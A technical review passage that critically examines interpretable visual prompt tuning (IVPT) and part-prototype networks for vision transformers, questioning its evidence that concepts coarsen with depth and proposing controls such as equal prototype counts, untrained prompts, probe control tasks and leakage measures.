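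They divided birds and faces into parts, averaged the patch tokens in each part and trained linear probes to predict attributes from each average. If each average mainly described its own part, a probe on the wing should predict wing colour much better than a probe on the head. They scored the probes by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when images with an attribute rank above those without it. For DINOv2, probes on the correct part scored only 0.032 higher than probes on other parts for birds, and 0.018 higher for faces.

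Real correlations could explain some of this, since birds with a black head often have black wings. The researchers repeated the test with attention between parts blocked at every layer, so that the parts could not exchange information. The advantage of the correct part rose to 0.062 on birds and 0.265 on faces, and all seven backbones tested both ways showed the same pattern. On faces, most of the similarity between parts came from the network mixing their information. Correlated attributes probably explain much more of the similarity on birds.

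With a backbone trained on chest X-rays, the region that best predicted a finding overlapped the area marked by radiologists 53% of the time on average. Blocking attention between regions raised this to 62%. An explanation shown to an auditor can therefore highlight one part of the chest while the model uses information from another.

IVPT also averages patch tokens late, so a small region doesn't guarantee a local concept. The leakage could vary with depth, because Du and colleagues' brain-recording experiment suggested that information about the main object gradually spreads to all patches. If so, a region at layer 9 could have more local content than a region of the same size at layer 12. The leakage study doesn't compare layers, so it can't confirm this. It did find that leakage can be avoided by finding the parts first and then processing each one separately from the start, but this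 roughly doubles the computation.

### How IVPT differs from earlier methods

The main difference from VPT-Deep is that IVPT prompts receive information from the image before they enter a layer. An IVPT prompt can therefore summarise the wing in a particular photograph and pass that summary to patches elsewhere in the image.

Other methods, such as Prompt Generation Networks (listed in Xiao and colleagues' survey), also generate prompts from each image. IVPT adds a visible region for each prompt and a link from these regions to those used for classification.

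The regions come from a line of work on part-prototype networks that began with ProtoPNet, introduced by Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*. ProtoPNet compares an image with stored examples of parts. For birds, it takes the 7 × 7 grid of vectors from the end of a convolutional network and measures the squared distance $d^2$ from each vector to each prototype. It turns the distance into a similarity,

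$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and keeps the highest similarity anywhere in the image. A weighted sum of these similarities gives the score for each class. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the best match to a head prototype scored 6.5 and the best match to a wing prototype 4.4.

This similarity is high only when the patch is close to the prototype, whereas IVPT's values show only which prototype is closest. ProtoPNet also replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class, so people can look at that patch to see what the prototype stands for. IVPT has no such step, so they have to infer a prototype's meaning from the regions assigned to it in many images.

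ProtoPNet has 10 prototypes per class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species. One of its training penalties pushes image patches away from the prototypes of other classes, so a prototype for a red breast works badly if several species have red breasts. IVPT shares its prototypes among all classes, so researchers can check whether the model uses the same concept for wrens and terns.

| | VPT-Deep | ProtoPNet | IVPT |
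|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | Separate prompts for each layer | 10 prototypes per class | Prototypes for each layer, shared by all classes |
| Layers | All | Last only | Last four, plus the final output |
| Use of the image to form a prompt | None | Has no prompts | Averages patch tokens in each region |
| Link between layers | None | None | Regions trained to match four final regions |
| Basis of the class score | Classification token | Best match to each prototype | Average of four concept scores |

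Wang and colleagues say that existing part-prototype methods use only the last layer and typically learn separate prototypes for each class. That is true of ProtoPNet but not of all its successors. *MCPNet* (Wang, Wang and Chiu, 2024) had already taken prototypes from several layers and classified images by how strongly each image matched all of them. That paper also describes three earlier methods, ProtoPShare, ProtoPool and ProtoTree, that merge prototypes or share them between classes. PDiscoFormer also shares its prototypes across all classes.

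MCPNet defines concepts differently from IVPT. It divides the channels of each layer into blocks, trains the blocks to be dissimilar and takes the main direction of variation within each block as a prototype. Several concepts can therefore respond to the same place in an image, as "red" and "wing" might. But MCPNet doesn't feed its concepts back into the network as prompts, and it has no loss that makes concepts at one layer combine into those at another.

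## What the IVPT experiments show about granularity

IVPT's experiments provide good evidence that its regions match recognisable parts of birds, but much weaker evidence that its concepts get coarser with depth. Most of the coarsening follows from giving deeper layers fewer prototypes.

*Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Hierarchical Concepts* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, described the prompts as a hierarchy. The version Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR replaces "hierarchical" with "cross-layer" in its title and abstract, but still reports a progression from fine concepts in lower layers to coarse ones in higher layers.

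### How the consistency and stability scores work

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind *CVPT*, introduced both scores in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. Researchers had mostly judged prototype networks by a few example images, which are easy to cherry-pick. The scores instead use the body points annotated in the CUB bird dataset to check where each prototype is most active.

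To locate prototype $j$ in image $x$, one measures how well it matches each position, enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image and finds the highest point. A 72 × 72 pixel box around that point represents the prototype's location. For each body part $i$, $o_{ji}(x)$ is 1 if the part's annotated point falls inside the box and 0 otherwise.

A prototype counts as consistent if the same part falls inside its box in at least 80% of the test images of its species. The consistency score is the share of the $M$ prototypes that pass:

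$$S_{\mathrm{con}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Bigl[\max_i \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}o_{ji}(x)\ge 0.8\Bigr].$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of those test images, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the stability score, one adds random noise $\xi$ to each image and checks whether the box still contains exactly the same parts:

$$S_{\mathrm{sta}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\mathbb{1}\bigl[o_j(x)=o_j(x+\xi)\bigr].$$

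Suppose a prototype's box contains the beak in nine out of ten images, the eye in seven and a wing in one. The beak's score is 0.9, so the prototype is consistent. If noise shifts the box so that it no longer contains the eye in three images, the prototype's stability is 0.7, even if the beak stays inside every time.

Huang and colleagues found that ProtoPNet scored only 15–32% for consistency on five convolutional backbones. Most of its prototypes therefore didn't consistently match one body part, although they appeared to in published examples.

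Neither score measures how fine a concept is. The box has a fixed size, so a prototype that covers only the beak and one that covers the whole head get the same score if both match best at the beak. On IVPT's 518 × 518 images, a 72-pixel box would cover about 2% of the image, or 26 of the 1,369 patches. Coarse concepts may even score lower on consistency, because a prototype that always covers the whole bird could match best on the back in one photograph and on the belly in the next.

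Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, use a measure closer to granularity, the share of the object that a prototype's highlighted region covers. They treat a low share as a sign that the prototype focuses on a part. But they define the highlighted region as the top 5% of pixels, so it is the same size for every prototype, and the share depends largely on how big the object is and whether the region falls on it.

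IVPT also requires a change to the consistency score, because its prototypes aren't assigned to species. With 10 prototypes, the share that pass can only be a multiple of 10%, so a score such as 75.3% must involve averaging. Wang and colleagues probably tested each prototype on each of the 200 species separately, with about 29 test images per species. If so, a prototype could pass by marking the head of every wren and the wing of every tern. The score would then measure a prototype's consistency within each species, but not whether it represents the same concept across species.

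### Results on birds and other objects

Wang and colleagues measured both scores at the second-to-last layer, which is layer 11 of 12 in DINOv2-B. IVPT has 10 prototypes there, plus one for the background. The table shows some of their results for DINOv2-B on the bird dataset.

| Method | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT-Deep | 14.6 | 39.5 | 89.1% |
| Gated Prompt Tuning | 34.6 | 60.1 | 89.5% |
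| ProtoPNet | 27.6 | 57.0 | 85.8% |
| Network of Huang and colleagues | 68.6 | 71.4 | 89.9% |
| VPT-Deep with prototypes | 70.2 | 72.5 | 90.3% |
| Gated Prompt Tuning with prototypes | 70.3 | 71.8 | 90.4% |
| IVPT | 75.3 | 75.9 | 90.8% |

The versions "with prototypes" keep their ordinary learned prompts and add IVPT-style prototypes after the last layer for classification. Adding these prototypes to VPT-Deep raises consistency by 55.6 points, compared with 60.7 for the full IVPT method. The proportion is similar for stability. More than 90% of the improvement over VPT-Deep can therefore come from regions at the network's output, even if the prompts inside it are no easier to interpret.

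VPT-Deep's low scores are hard to interpret because a learned prompt has no region, so its score depends on how one makes a map for it. A map of the prompt's attention to the patches, for example, could look meaningless even if the prompt had a clear function, because those attention weights don't affect the prediction.

IVPT still beats VPT-Deep with prototypes on all five backbones, by 1.7 to 10.7 points in consistency and 2.0 to 6.7 in stability. It also has the highest accuracy on all five, whereas Prompt-CAM was less accurate than a simple linear classifier. So there is fairly strong evidence that IVPT's regions match body parts better than those of most alternatives.

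The main exception is DINOv2-S, the smallest DINOv2 model tested, where IVPT's consistency is 63.5, compared with 65.7 for the network of Huang and colleagues and 65.4 for Gated Prompt Tuning with prototypes. Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller models have too little capacity to be both interpretable and accurate. But IVPT has the best consistency on DeiT-S, which is also a ViT-S.

The IVPT experiments also used PartImageNet and PASCAL-Part, with each annotated part reduced to a single point, such as its centre. These results also use DINOv2-B.

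| Dataset and measure | IVPT | VPT-Deep | Network of Huang and colleagues | ProtoPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet, consistency | 63.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 47.5 |
| PartImageNet, stability | 71.5 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 56.9 |
| PartImageNet, accuracy | 74.2% | 73.9% | 66.9% | 61.9% |
| PASCAL-Part, consistency | 72.6 | 61.5 | 67.2 | 52.3 |
| PASCAL-Part, stability | 77.4 | 62.9 | 68.6 | 45.9 |
| PASCAL-Part, accuracy | 86.4% | 85.9% | 78.9% | 75.1% |

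The published table doesn't indicate whether its version of VPT-Deep includes prototypes. The consistency scores of 54.2 and 61.5 are much closer to the bird result with prototypes (70.2) than to the one without them (14.6), so it probably does. That would make the comparison with IVPT fairer.

The PASCAL-Part results may also contain an error. IVPT's consistency and stability scores, 72.6 and 77.4, are identical to its scores with the larger DINOv2-L on the bird dataset. A copying mistake seems at least as likely as a coincidence, so these two scores deserve less weight.

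Later work gives further reasons to compare scores carefully. *OPAL* (2026), which introduces another prototype method, suggests that a competing method's top consistency score may come partly from using part masks during training. IVPT uses no part masks, but its part-shaping losses reward distinct regions that follow the object. Removing two mechanisms from OPAL left its accuracy intact but markedly lowered both scores. Huang and colleagues had found that more accurate prototype networks generally scored higher, but evidently this doesn't always hold.

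The number of prototypes can also affect the scores. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) evaluates its method with three prototypes per class and reports that using more would increase its advantage. Even if researchers computed the scores at every IVPT layer, differences between a layer with 16 foreground prototypes and one with 7 might be partly due to the number of prototypes.

The published scores come from a single layer of each model. They can show that the concepts at layer 11 match body parts, but not whether concepts at layer 9 are finer than those at layer 12.

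### Why the regions grow with depth

Wang and colleagues support the fine-to-coarse claim with region maps for three photographs, in which regions are small at the first prompted layers and larger at later ones. But because IVPT assigns every patch to exactly one prototype, the mean region size is just the number of patches (1,369) divided by the number of prototypes. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that the background takes up 60% of the image at every layer.

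| Layer (of 12) | Prototypes, including background | Mean region, in patches | Mean foreground region if background covers 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17 | 81 | 34 |
| 10 | 14 | 98 | 42 |
| 11 | 11 | 124 | 55 |
| 12 | 8 | 171 | 78 |

The mean region more than doubles in size between layers 9 and 12. A backbone with random weights would give the same averages in the third column, and so would cutting the grid into 17 arbitrary pieces and then into 8, because the average depends only on the number of pieces. Leaving out the background doesn't solve this problem, because the remaining prototypes still divide up a bird of the same size.

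The number of prototypes doesn't determine how many of them claim patches in a particular image, or how evenly they divide the patches. If only 8 of the 17 prototypes at layer 9 claimed patches in a typical photograph, their regions would average 171 patches, the same as at layer 12 with all 8 prototypes in use. Wang and colleagues show maps from five backbones and note that some produce finer regions than others. If the backbones had the same number of prototypes, these differences must come from unused prototypes or from how unevenly the patches are divided.

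Another figure from Wang and colleagues shows maps with 16, 13, 10, 7 and 4 prototypes. The regions get larger as the number of prototypes falls, and Wang and colleagues say that more prototypes give finer regions. The first four numbers match the foreground prototype counts at the four prompted layers, and the last matches the count at the final output. If the maps come from those layers, the figure can't separate the effect of depth from that of the prototype count.

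Aniraj and colleagues provide clearer evidence because they varied the number of parts at a fixed depth, the final output of DINOv2-B. They measured how accurately the regions' centres predict the annotated body points, and how well the regions agree with the annotated parts after correcting for chance.

| Number of parts | Error in predicting body points | Agreement with bird parts | Classification accuracy |
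|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.4% | 25.1% | 89.1% |
| 8 | 6.0% | 43.5% | 88.8% |
| 16 | 5.7% | 55.8% | 88.7% |

The error might fall partly because more regions provide more centres to predict from. The chance-corrected agreement is more convincing, and it more than doubles, so the last layer's features can separate a bird into fairly fine parts when the method has enough prototypes. IVPT's regions at layer 12 are therefore probably coarse mainly because its designers gave that layer only seven foreground prototypes.

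The claim also covers only a small range of depths, since IVPT's "shallow" prompts begin at the fourth layer from the end. The backbone studies described earlier found many features for objects and their parts by that depth. We can't tell from a region's size that a prompt represents something "low-level" rather than an object or part.

### Equal and decreasing numbers of prototypes

One ablation, a test that changes or removes part of the method, comes closer to a fair comparison. Wang and colleagues compared models that have fewer prototypes at deeper layers to models that have 10 at every prompted layer. The numbers exclude the background, and each cell gives consistency, stability and accuracy.

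| Prompted layers | Decreasing numbers | Results with decreasing numbers | Results with 10 at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 10, 7 | 70.7 / 71.8 / 89.8% | 67.2 / 72.6 / 89.6% |
| Last 3 | 13, 10, 7 | 73.7 / 73.0 / 90.3% | 74.4 / 70.7 / 90.5% |
| Last 4 | 16, 13, 10, 7 | 75.3 / 75.9 / 90.8% | 75.6 / 71.2 / 90.5% |
| Last 5 | 19, 16, 13, 10, 7 | 66.6 / 68.1 / 90.1% | 64.3 / 67.4 / 89.7% |

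Wang and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of prompts layer by layer makes the model more interpretable by capturing concepts at several granularities. The four-layer model's stability score partly supports this, as it is 4.7 points higher with decreasing numbers. Consistency shows no clear pattern, since decreasing numbers do better with two or five prompted layers and slightly worse with three or four. Accuracy differs by 0.3 points between the four-layer models, or about 17 of the 5,794 test images.

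All these scores come from the second-to-last layer, which has 10 prototypes in both designs. The comparison therefore shows how the number of prototypes at other layers affects scores at that layer, not which granularity suits each depth.

The four-layer model with 10 prototypes and a background at every layer would be better for finding a trend. Its mean region is always 124 patches, so the design doesn't force the regions to grow. A change from parts to wholes there would be more informative than the growth in the standard model, but the ablation reports only the usual scores at one layer.

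The ablations do show that using several layers helps. With decreasing numbers, going from one prompted layer to four raises consistency from 62.5 to 75.3, stability from 65.2 to 75.9 and accuracy from 89.5% to 90.8%. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues built up the method one component at a time:

| Components | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the last layer only, with attention over the whole image | 62.7 | 64.3 | 88.4% |
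| Plus position maps | 63.5 | 66.7 | 88.7% |
| Plus averaging within regions | 65.4 | 68.3 | 89.8% |
| Plus prototypes at several layers | 70.4 | 70.9 | 90.5% |
| Plus merging fine prompts into coarse groups | 75.3 | 75.9 | 90.8% |

The last two components link the layers and together add 9.9 points of consistency and 7.6 of stability. Each component's contribution might differ if they were added in another order, but links between layers do seem to help the regions match body parts. This advantage of IVPT doesn't depend on whether the layers of a frozen backbone naturally go from fine to coarse.

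Adding a fifth prompted layer, layer 8 of 12, reverses much of the gain. Consistency falls from 75.3 to 66.6 with decreasing numbers of prompts and from 75.6 to 64.3 with equal numbers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to semantic confusion, because shallower layers contain fewer explainable concepts. That fits the evidence that earlier features more often represent colours and textures, which several body parts can share.

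However, the scores still describe layer 11, so they don't show what the prototypes at layer 8 represent. The drop could also come from training. The consistency loss pushes the regions at layer 8 to match the four final regions, and it can do this by changing the final regions. If layer 8's tokens don't separate the parts cleanly, this matching could make the regions worse at every other layer. IVPT works less well when it extends to layers before the last third of the network, so its results may not hold for those layers.

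### Overlap between fine and coarse regions

To test how well the layers fit together, Wang and colleagues combined the fine regions in each group and measured their overlap with the matching coarse region. On validation images of birds, the average intersection over union was 98.7% for the first prompted layer, 98.9% for the second and 99.2% for the third. They take this as confirmation that fine concepts combine into high-level ones.

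IVPT's consistency loss directly rewards this overlap, so the result shows that training achieved its goal and that the overlap carries over to images outside the training set. That is useful for tracing a coarse region back to smaller ones, but it doesn't show that the smaller regions are meaningful. Four random pieces of a bird's head would also add up to the head and score 100%.

The high overlap also weakens the fine-to-coarse claim for the four merged prompts that actually enter the network at each layer. For any two regions $A$ and $B$,

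$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)\le\frac{\min(|A|,|B|)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}.$$

An overlap of 98.7% means that the combined regions at the first prompted layer differ in size from the coarse regions by about 1.3% on average. The four prompts inserted at layer 9 cover almost the same areas as the four inserted at later layers, so they are about equally coarse in spatial extent.

Their content could still differ, because the patch tokens change from layer to layer, but the overlap measurement can't detect this.

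### What people saw in the regions

Wang and colleagues also asked 20 people to describe 100 regions from bird photographs in their own words. The descriptions matched the intended meaning of the prototypes 97.5% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave average ratings of 4.7 for how well the deeper layers preserved detail, 4.8 for how well they captured broader concepts and 4.8 for how natural the transition seemed.

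The first result suggests that people can easily name the regions, which matters for an explanation. But IVPT learns its prototypes without part names, so people give each prototype a meaning only after looking at its regions. If the researchers named a prototype "wing" because it covered wings, participants who saw the same regions would probably call it a wing too. Their agreement would show that the region is recognisable, but not that the network uses it as a concept of a wing.

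The ratings are more relevant to depth but harder to interpret, because the study describes no control condition. Participants might also have given high ratings to a bird divided by hand into 16 pieces and then into 7 larger ones, so it is unclear how much of the 4.8 reflects what IVPT learned. Schlinge and colleagues also warn that confirmation bias and subjective understanding make it hard for people to correctly guess a model's prediction from its explanation.

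A region map can't support some of the study's claims about its examples. According to the study, the shallow prototypes in a Cactus Wren capture individual breast feathers, and the deep ones preserve this texture within a broader anatomical concept. A map can show that a small region lies inside a larger one, but not whether the larger region's vector still contains information about feathers.

Another example describes a progression from the curved edge of a Red-winged Blackbird's wing at the first prompted layer to the bird's red shoulder patch at the second. The patch is a marking on the wing, so this isn't clearly a step from a part to a whole. It also isn't obvious whether a coloured marking is more or less abstract than a shape.

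### Concepts that match the wrong thing

The regions also make some mistakes visible. In crowded scenes, a prototype that usually marks birds' legs sometimes responds to branches with a similar texture and gives them high importance. Another prototype, associated with sharks, responds to the texture of water. Wang and colleagues argue that people who see such errors can correct the training data or remove the prototype. VPT-Deep does not link its prompts to image regions, so a similar error would be harder to find.

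The prostate cancer example in the IVPT paper suggests how an auditor could use this. IVPT divides microscope images of tissue into regions and gives each concept an importance score. From grade 3 to grade 5, the most aggressive, the score for the concept interpreted as glandular vesicles rises to about 0.6, while the score for general tissue falls. This is plausible, since changes in the glands are a main sign of this cancer, and a pathologist could check whether the highlighted regions are glands. But the scores come from the final concepts, so they don't show what prompts at different layers contribute.

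The mistake with the branches shows why a region's size and name can be poor guides to granularity. The prototype usually marks a bird's leg, but it may be responding to something thin with a scaly texture. If so, the region it marks is a body part, but its level of abstraction is that of a texture. Photographs of birds on open ground would not show which it responds to, because the leg may be the only thing in them with that texture.

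## Tests that would support a claim about depth

If prompts at layer 12 match larger parts of a bird than prompts at layer 4, the cause could be the number of prototypes at each layer, the frozen backbone, chance, or what the prompts learned. Only the last would support a claim about the prompts, and none of the experiments described so far rules out all the others. Most of the necessary tests already exist in research on heatmaps, probes and part prototypes.

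### Varying the layer and the number of prototypes separately

In IVPT's standard design, deeper layers have fewer prototypes. Across layers 9 to 12, the correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of the prototype count is −0.99, so a statistical adjustment after training can hardly separate the effect of depth from the effect of prototype count. Researchers have to vary the two separately when they train the models.

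The simplest test is to use the same number of prototypes at every layer, as in one of the IVPT ablations, and measure coarseness at each layer. Another is to reverse the design, with 7, 10, 13 and 16 prototypes from layer 9 to layer 12. Regions should then become finer at deeper layers if the prototype count drives coarseness, but coarser if depth does. A flat result would be ambiguous, because both effects could be real and cancel out.

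A grid avoids this problem by training models with several different counts at each layer. If $G$ is the chosen measure of coarseness, $\ell$ the layer and $m$ the number of prototypes, one can then fit

$$G=a+b\,\ell+c\log m+\text{error}.$$

The slope $b$ is the change per layer at a fixed count, and $c$ is the effect of the count. The test also requires training without IVPT's consistency loss, because that loss trains the regions at every layer to fit the same four final regions.

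*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) shows why measuring the contribution of a two-level design requires a comparison with a single-level method that has the same number of parts. Dividing a bird into coarse parts and then into sub-parts raised chance-corrected agreement with the annotated body points from 31.5% to 51.0%. An ordinary single-level method with the same number of parts reached 35.0%, so having more parts accounts for only 3.5 of the 19.5 points gained.

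### Comparing the prompts with the backbone

Even with equal counts, a difference between layers could come from the backbone, whose patch tokens may form larger groups at deeper layers even without prompts. One can check this by running the original network without prompts and clustering the patch tokens entering each layer. A standard method, k-means, places $m$ centres among the tokens and assigns each token to the nearest centre. This is close to what IVPT's prototypes do, but without class labels, part-shaping losses or position maps.

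The prompts' own contribution at layer $\ell$ is then

$$D_\ell=G_\ell^{\text{prompt}}-G_\ell^{\text{raw}}.$$

If $G^{\text{prompt}}$ rises with depth but $D$ stays flat, the regions get coarser because of the backbone. If $D$ also rises, training has added to the trend. The clusters should be computed across many photographs at once, so that a cluster can represent the same thing in each. IVPT's position embeddings also need to stay frozen, so that both methods group the same patch tokens.

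For ordinary learned prompts, which have no regions, randomly chosen patch tokens inserted as prompts can serve as the baseline instead.

### Untrained and shuffled controls

A method for interpreting prompts may produce sensible pictures even when the prompts contain no meaningful information. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this for heatmaps that highlight the pixels behind a prediction. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputed the heatmaps at each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which can be memorised but have no real connection to the images.

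Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Heatmaps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights, although the ranking of the signed pixel scores no longer matched the original. Some of the heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people can't judge by eye whether a heatmap depends on the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied the same layer-by-layer test to a vision transformer in 2025, and its heatmaps changed substantially, as they should.

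The equivalent test for prompts is to repeat the whole analysis with untrained prompts. This matters most at shallow layers, where Wang, Fan and colleagues found that prompts stay close to their starting values.

A claim about depth also needs a control for prompts that have trained only a little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders for language models with versions in which some parts stayed random or nearly random. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and worked about as well for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). One could restrict prompts in the same way to test whether the trend with depth remains.

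Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. In many settings, autoencoders trained on random models received interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on real ones. They recommend measuring how abstract the features are. This would also better support a claim about depth, because a feature can be easy to describe just because it is simple, such as "green".

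Swapping prompts between layers tests whether a trend with depth comes from the prompts or from the layers. One reads layer 11's prompts with layer 2's tokens, and layer 2's prompts with layer 11's tokens. If the readings at layer 2 still look fine-grained and those at layer 11 still look coarse, the trend comes from the layers.

IVPT also needs a control for position. As evidence of a high-level concept, Wang and colleagues show a prototype that marks the heads of horses and dogs and the noses of aeroplanes. But photographs often have similar layouts, which the position maps can learn. One can test this by assigning patches using the position maps alone, or by laying the regions from one photograph over another. If the scores barely change, the regions mostly reflect where things tend to appear.

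### Control tasks for probes

Probes raise a similar problem, because a probe can learn a task that the layer's features don't represent in any useful way. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech from the word vectors of the language model ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

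| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 represents parts of speech slightly better than layer 2 when measured by accuracy, but clearly worse when measured by selectivity. Layer 1 may have higher accuracy only because individual words are easier to recognise there. Comparing broad and narrow labels across the layers of a vision transformer could mislead in the same way. Random groups of classes, like those Malashin and colleagues used, would work as a control task if researchers tested them at every layer.

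A probe that predicts which body part a patch shows could rely on the patch's position, just as a language probe could rely on the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for position in the reasoning steps of language models. One gives every position a fixed random label. The other shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position, so a probe can learn only how common each label is there. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The same control would work for patches by shuffling labels among photographs at the same grid position.

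Selectivity can be misleading because a high control score doesn't always come from the probe. The layer may itself contain the information that makes a random task easy, such as the identity of a word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which made it look the least selective, although the paper's other tests gave the opposite result. Publishing each layer's accuracy on both the real and control tasks is therefore better than publishing only the difference.

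### Whether a region's content comes from that region

The match between a prompt and a small region may depend on something else in the image, so the region's size doesn't show that the prompt is fine-grained. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added noise too faint for people to notice to photographs of birds. ProtoPNet then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received. It still named the species correctly, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the mismatch.

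Their other experiment is more realistic, since noise designed to mislead a network is rare in practice. They compressed the training images of half the species as low-quality JPEGs. Prototypes for those species matched compressed test images well and the original versions much less well, although the two looked nearly identical. A prototype that people would call "wing" may therefore respond partly to compression. Shallow layers are closer to the pixels and might be more sensitive to this, so it is worth recompressing the test images to check whether the measured trend changes.

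In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) altered only the pixels outside the box that a prototype highlights. In one example, this reduced the match inside the box by 75%. They used an algorithm to find the most damaging changes, so their results show how much outside pixels can matter, but not how much they usually do.

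Tomczyk and colleagues tested vision transformers more directly by passing each region's patches through the network without the rest of the image. The accuracy of PDiscoFormer, the source of IVPT's part-shaping losses, fell from 88.8% to 55.9% on birds, but retraining its last layers on isolated regions raised it to 85.1%. Much of the initial drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than a lack of information in the parts.

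Tomczyk and colleagues' other measurements are harder to explain away. When they painted over a part with the image's average colour, PDiscoFormer kept 66% of its original evidence for that part. High consistency doesn't prevent this, since the competing method with the most consistent parts (63.0) kept 85.6%. In their own model, removing the other parts from the image changed one part's score by 20.4%, but only when attention could connect the parts.

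IVPT wasn't among the methods tested, but it also averages patch tokens after many rounds of attention. To see how this affects depth, one could compute each prompt twice at every layer, once from the full image and once from its region alone. Let $p_{k\ell}$ and $p_{k\ell}^{\text{alone}}$ be the two versions. Then

$$\mathrm{Leak}_\ell=1-\operatorname{mean}_k\cos\bigl(p_{k\ell},\,p_{k\ell}^{\text{alone}}\bigr)$$

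is near zero if the regions supply their own content. If it rises with depth, deep prompts describe more of the image than their regions suggest, and a region map would understate how coarse they are. Raw tokens again provide the baseline.

### Disabling prompts at one depth

The tests so far concern what prompts contain. Researchers have to change the prompts and measure the model's errors to find out what it uses them for.

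Deleting the prompts at a layer also shifts their share of attention back to the image tokens, as Park and Chung's decomposition implies. If the prompts received a share $\alpha_a$ of token $a$'s attention, deleting them makes everything the token receives from the image $1/(1-\alpha_a)$ times as large, or 1.67 times for a share of 40%. The resulting errors could come from this rescaling rather than from the loss of a concept.

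A gentler method keeps each prompt's key but changes its value. With $o_a$ again standing for the output without prompts, the options at one layer are:

| Change to the prompts | Output of attention for token $a$ |
|---|---|
| None | $(1-\alpha_a)\,o_a+\sum_j A_{aj}v_j$ |
| Delete them | $o_a$ |
| Set their values to zero | $(1-\alpha_a)\,o_a$ |
| Give all of them their average value $\bar v$ | $(1-\alpha_a)\,o_a+\alpha_a\bar v$ |

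The last option is the best test of whether the prompts' separate contents matter, because the attention weights stay the same and the token still receives a typical value. The altered tokens still affect later layers, so the separation is exact only within the layer.

Even with this method, a single drop in accuracy is weak evidence. If changing shallow prompts makes a model worse at locating body parts, the reason may be that shallow prompts affect every task more, since more layers follow them, or that locating parts is a fragile task. The invented numbers below show the extra errors, in percentage points, for two possible outcomes.

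| Prompts changed | Outcome A: body parts | Outcome A: whole bird | Outcome B: body parts | Outcome B: whole bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 2–4 of 12 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Layers 9–11 of 12 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

In outcome A, shallow prompts matter twice as much as deep prompts for both tasks, and the body-part task is three times as fragile at both depths. This pattern can occur without any prompt specialising. Outcome B is a double dissociation, in which shallow prompts matter more for one task and deep prompts matter more for the other. General importance can't explain outcome B, because it would favour the same layers in both tasks. A difference in fragility between the tasks can't explain it either, because the depths are compared within each task.

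Outcome B would still leave some doubt about what the prompts represent, because shallow prompts might help locate a beak by sharpening edges, without representing beaks.

Broad and narrow labels, such as family and species, are nested. A model that predicts the right species also gets the family right, so a drop in species accuracy can automatically lower family accuracy. It is better to measure how often the model predicts the right family, and then how often it predicts the right species when the family is correct.

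Swapping prompts between models is a more specific test of whether a layer's prompts represent broad or narrow categories. One model is trained to classify images by family and another by species, and the family model's prompts at a single layer are then moved into the species model. If deep prompts represent broad categories in both models, the swap should reduce the species model's accuracy relatively little at deep layers. Prompts trained together also adapt to one another, so the drop in accuracy should be compared with the drop from swapping in prompts from a second species model trained from different random starting values.

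### Blind raters

People can judge some things that annotated body points can't measure, such as whether a region shows a texture or a part. But explanations tend to persuade them. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. When participants saw one of ProtoPNet's predictions with its explanation, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones.

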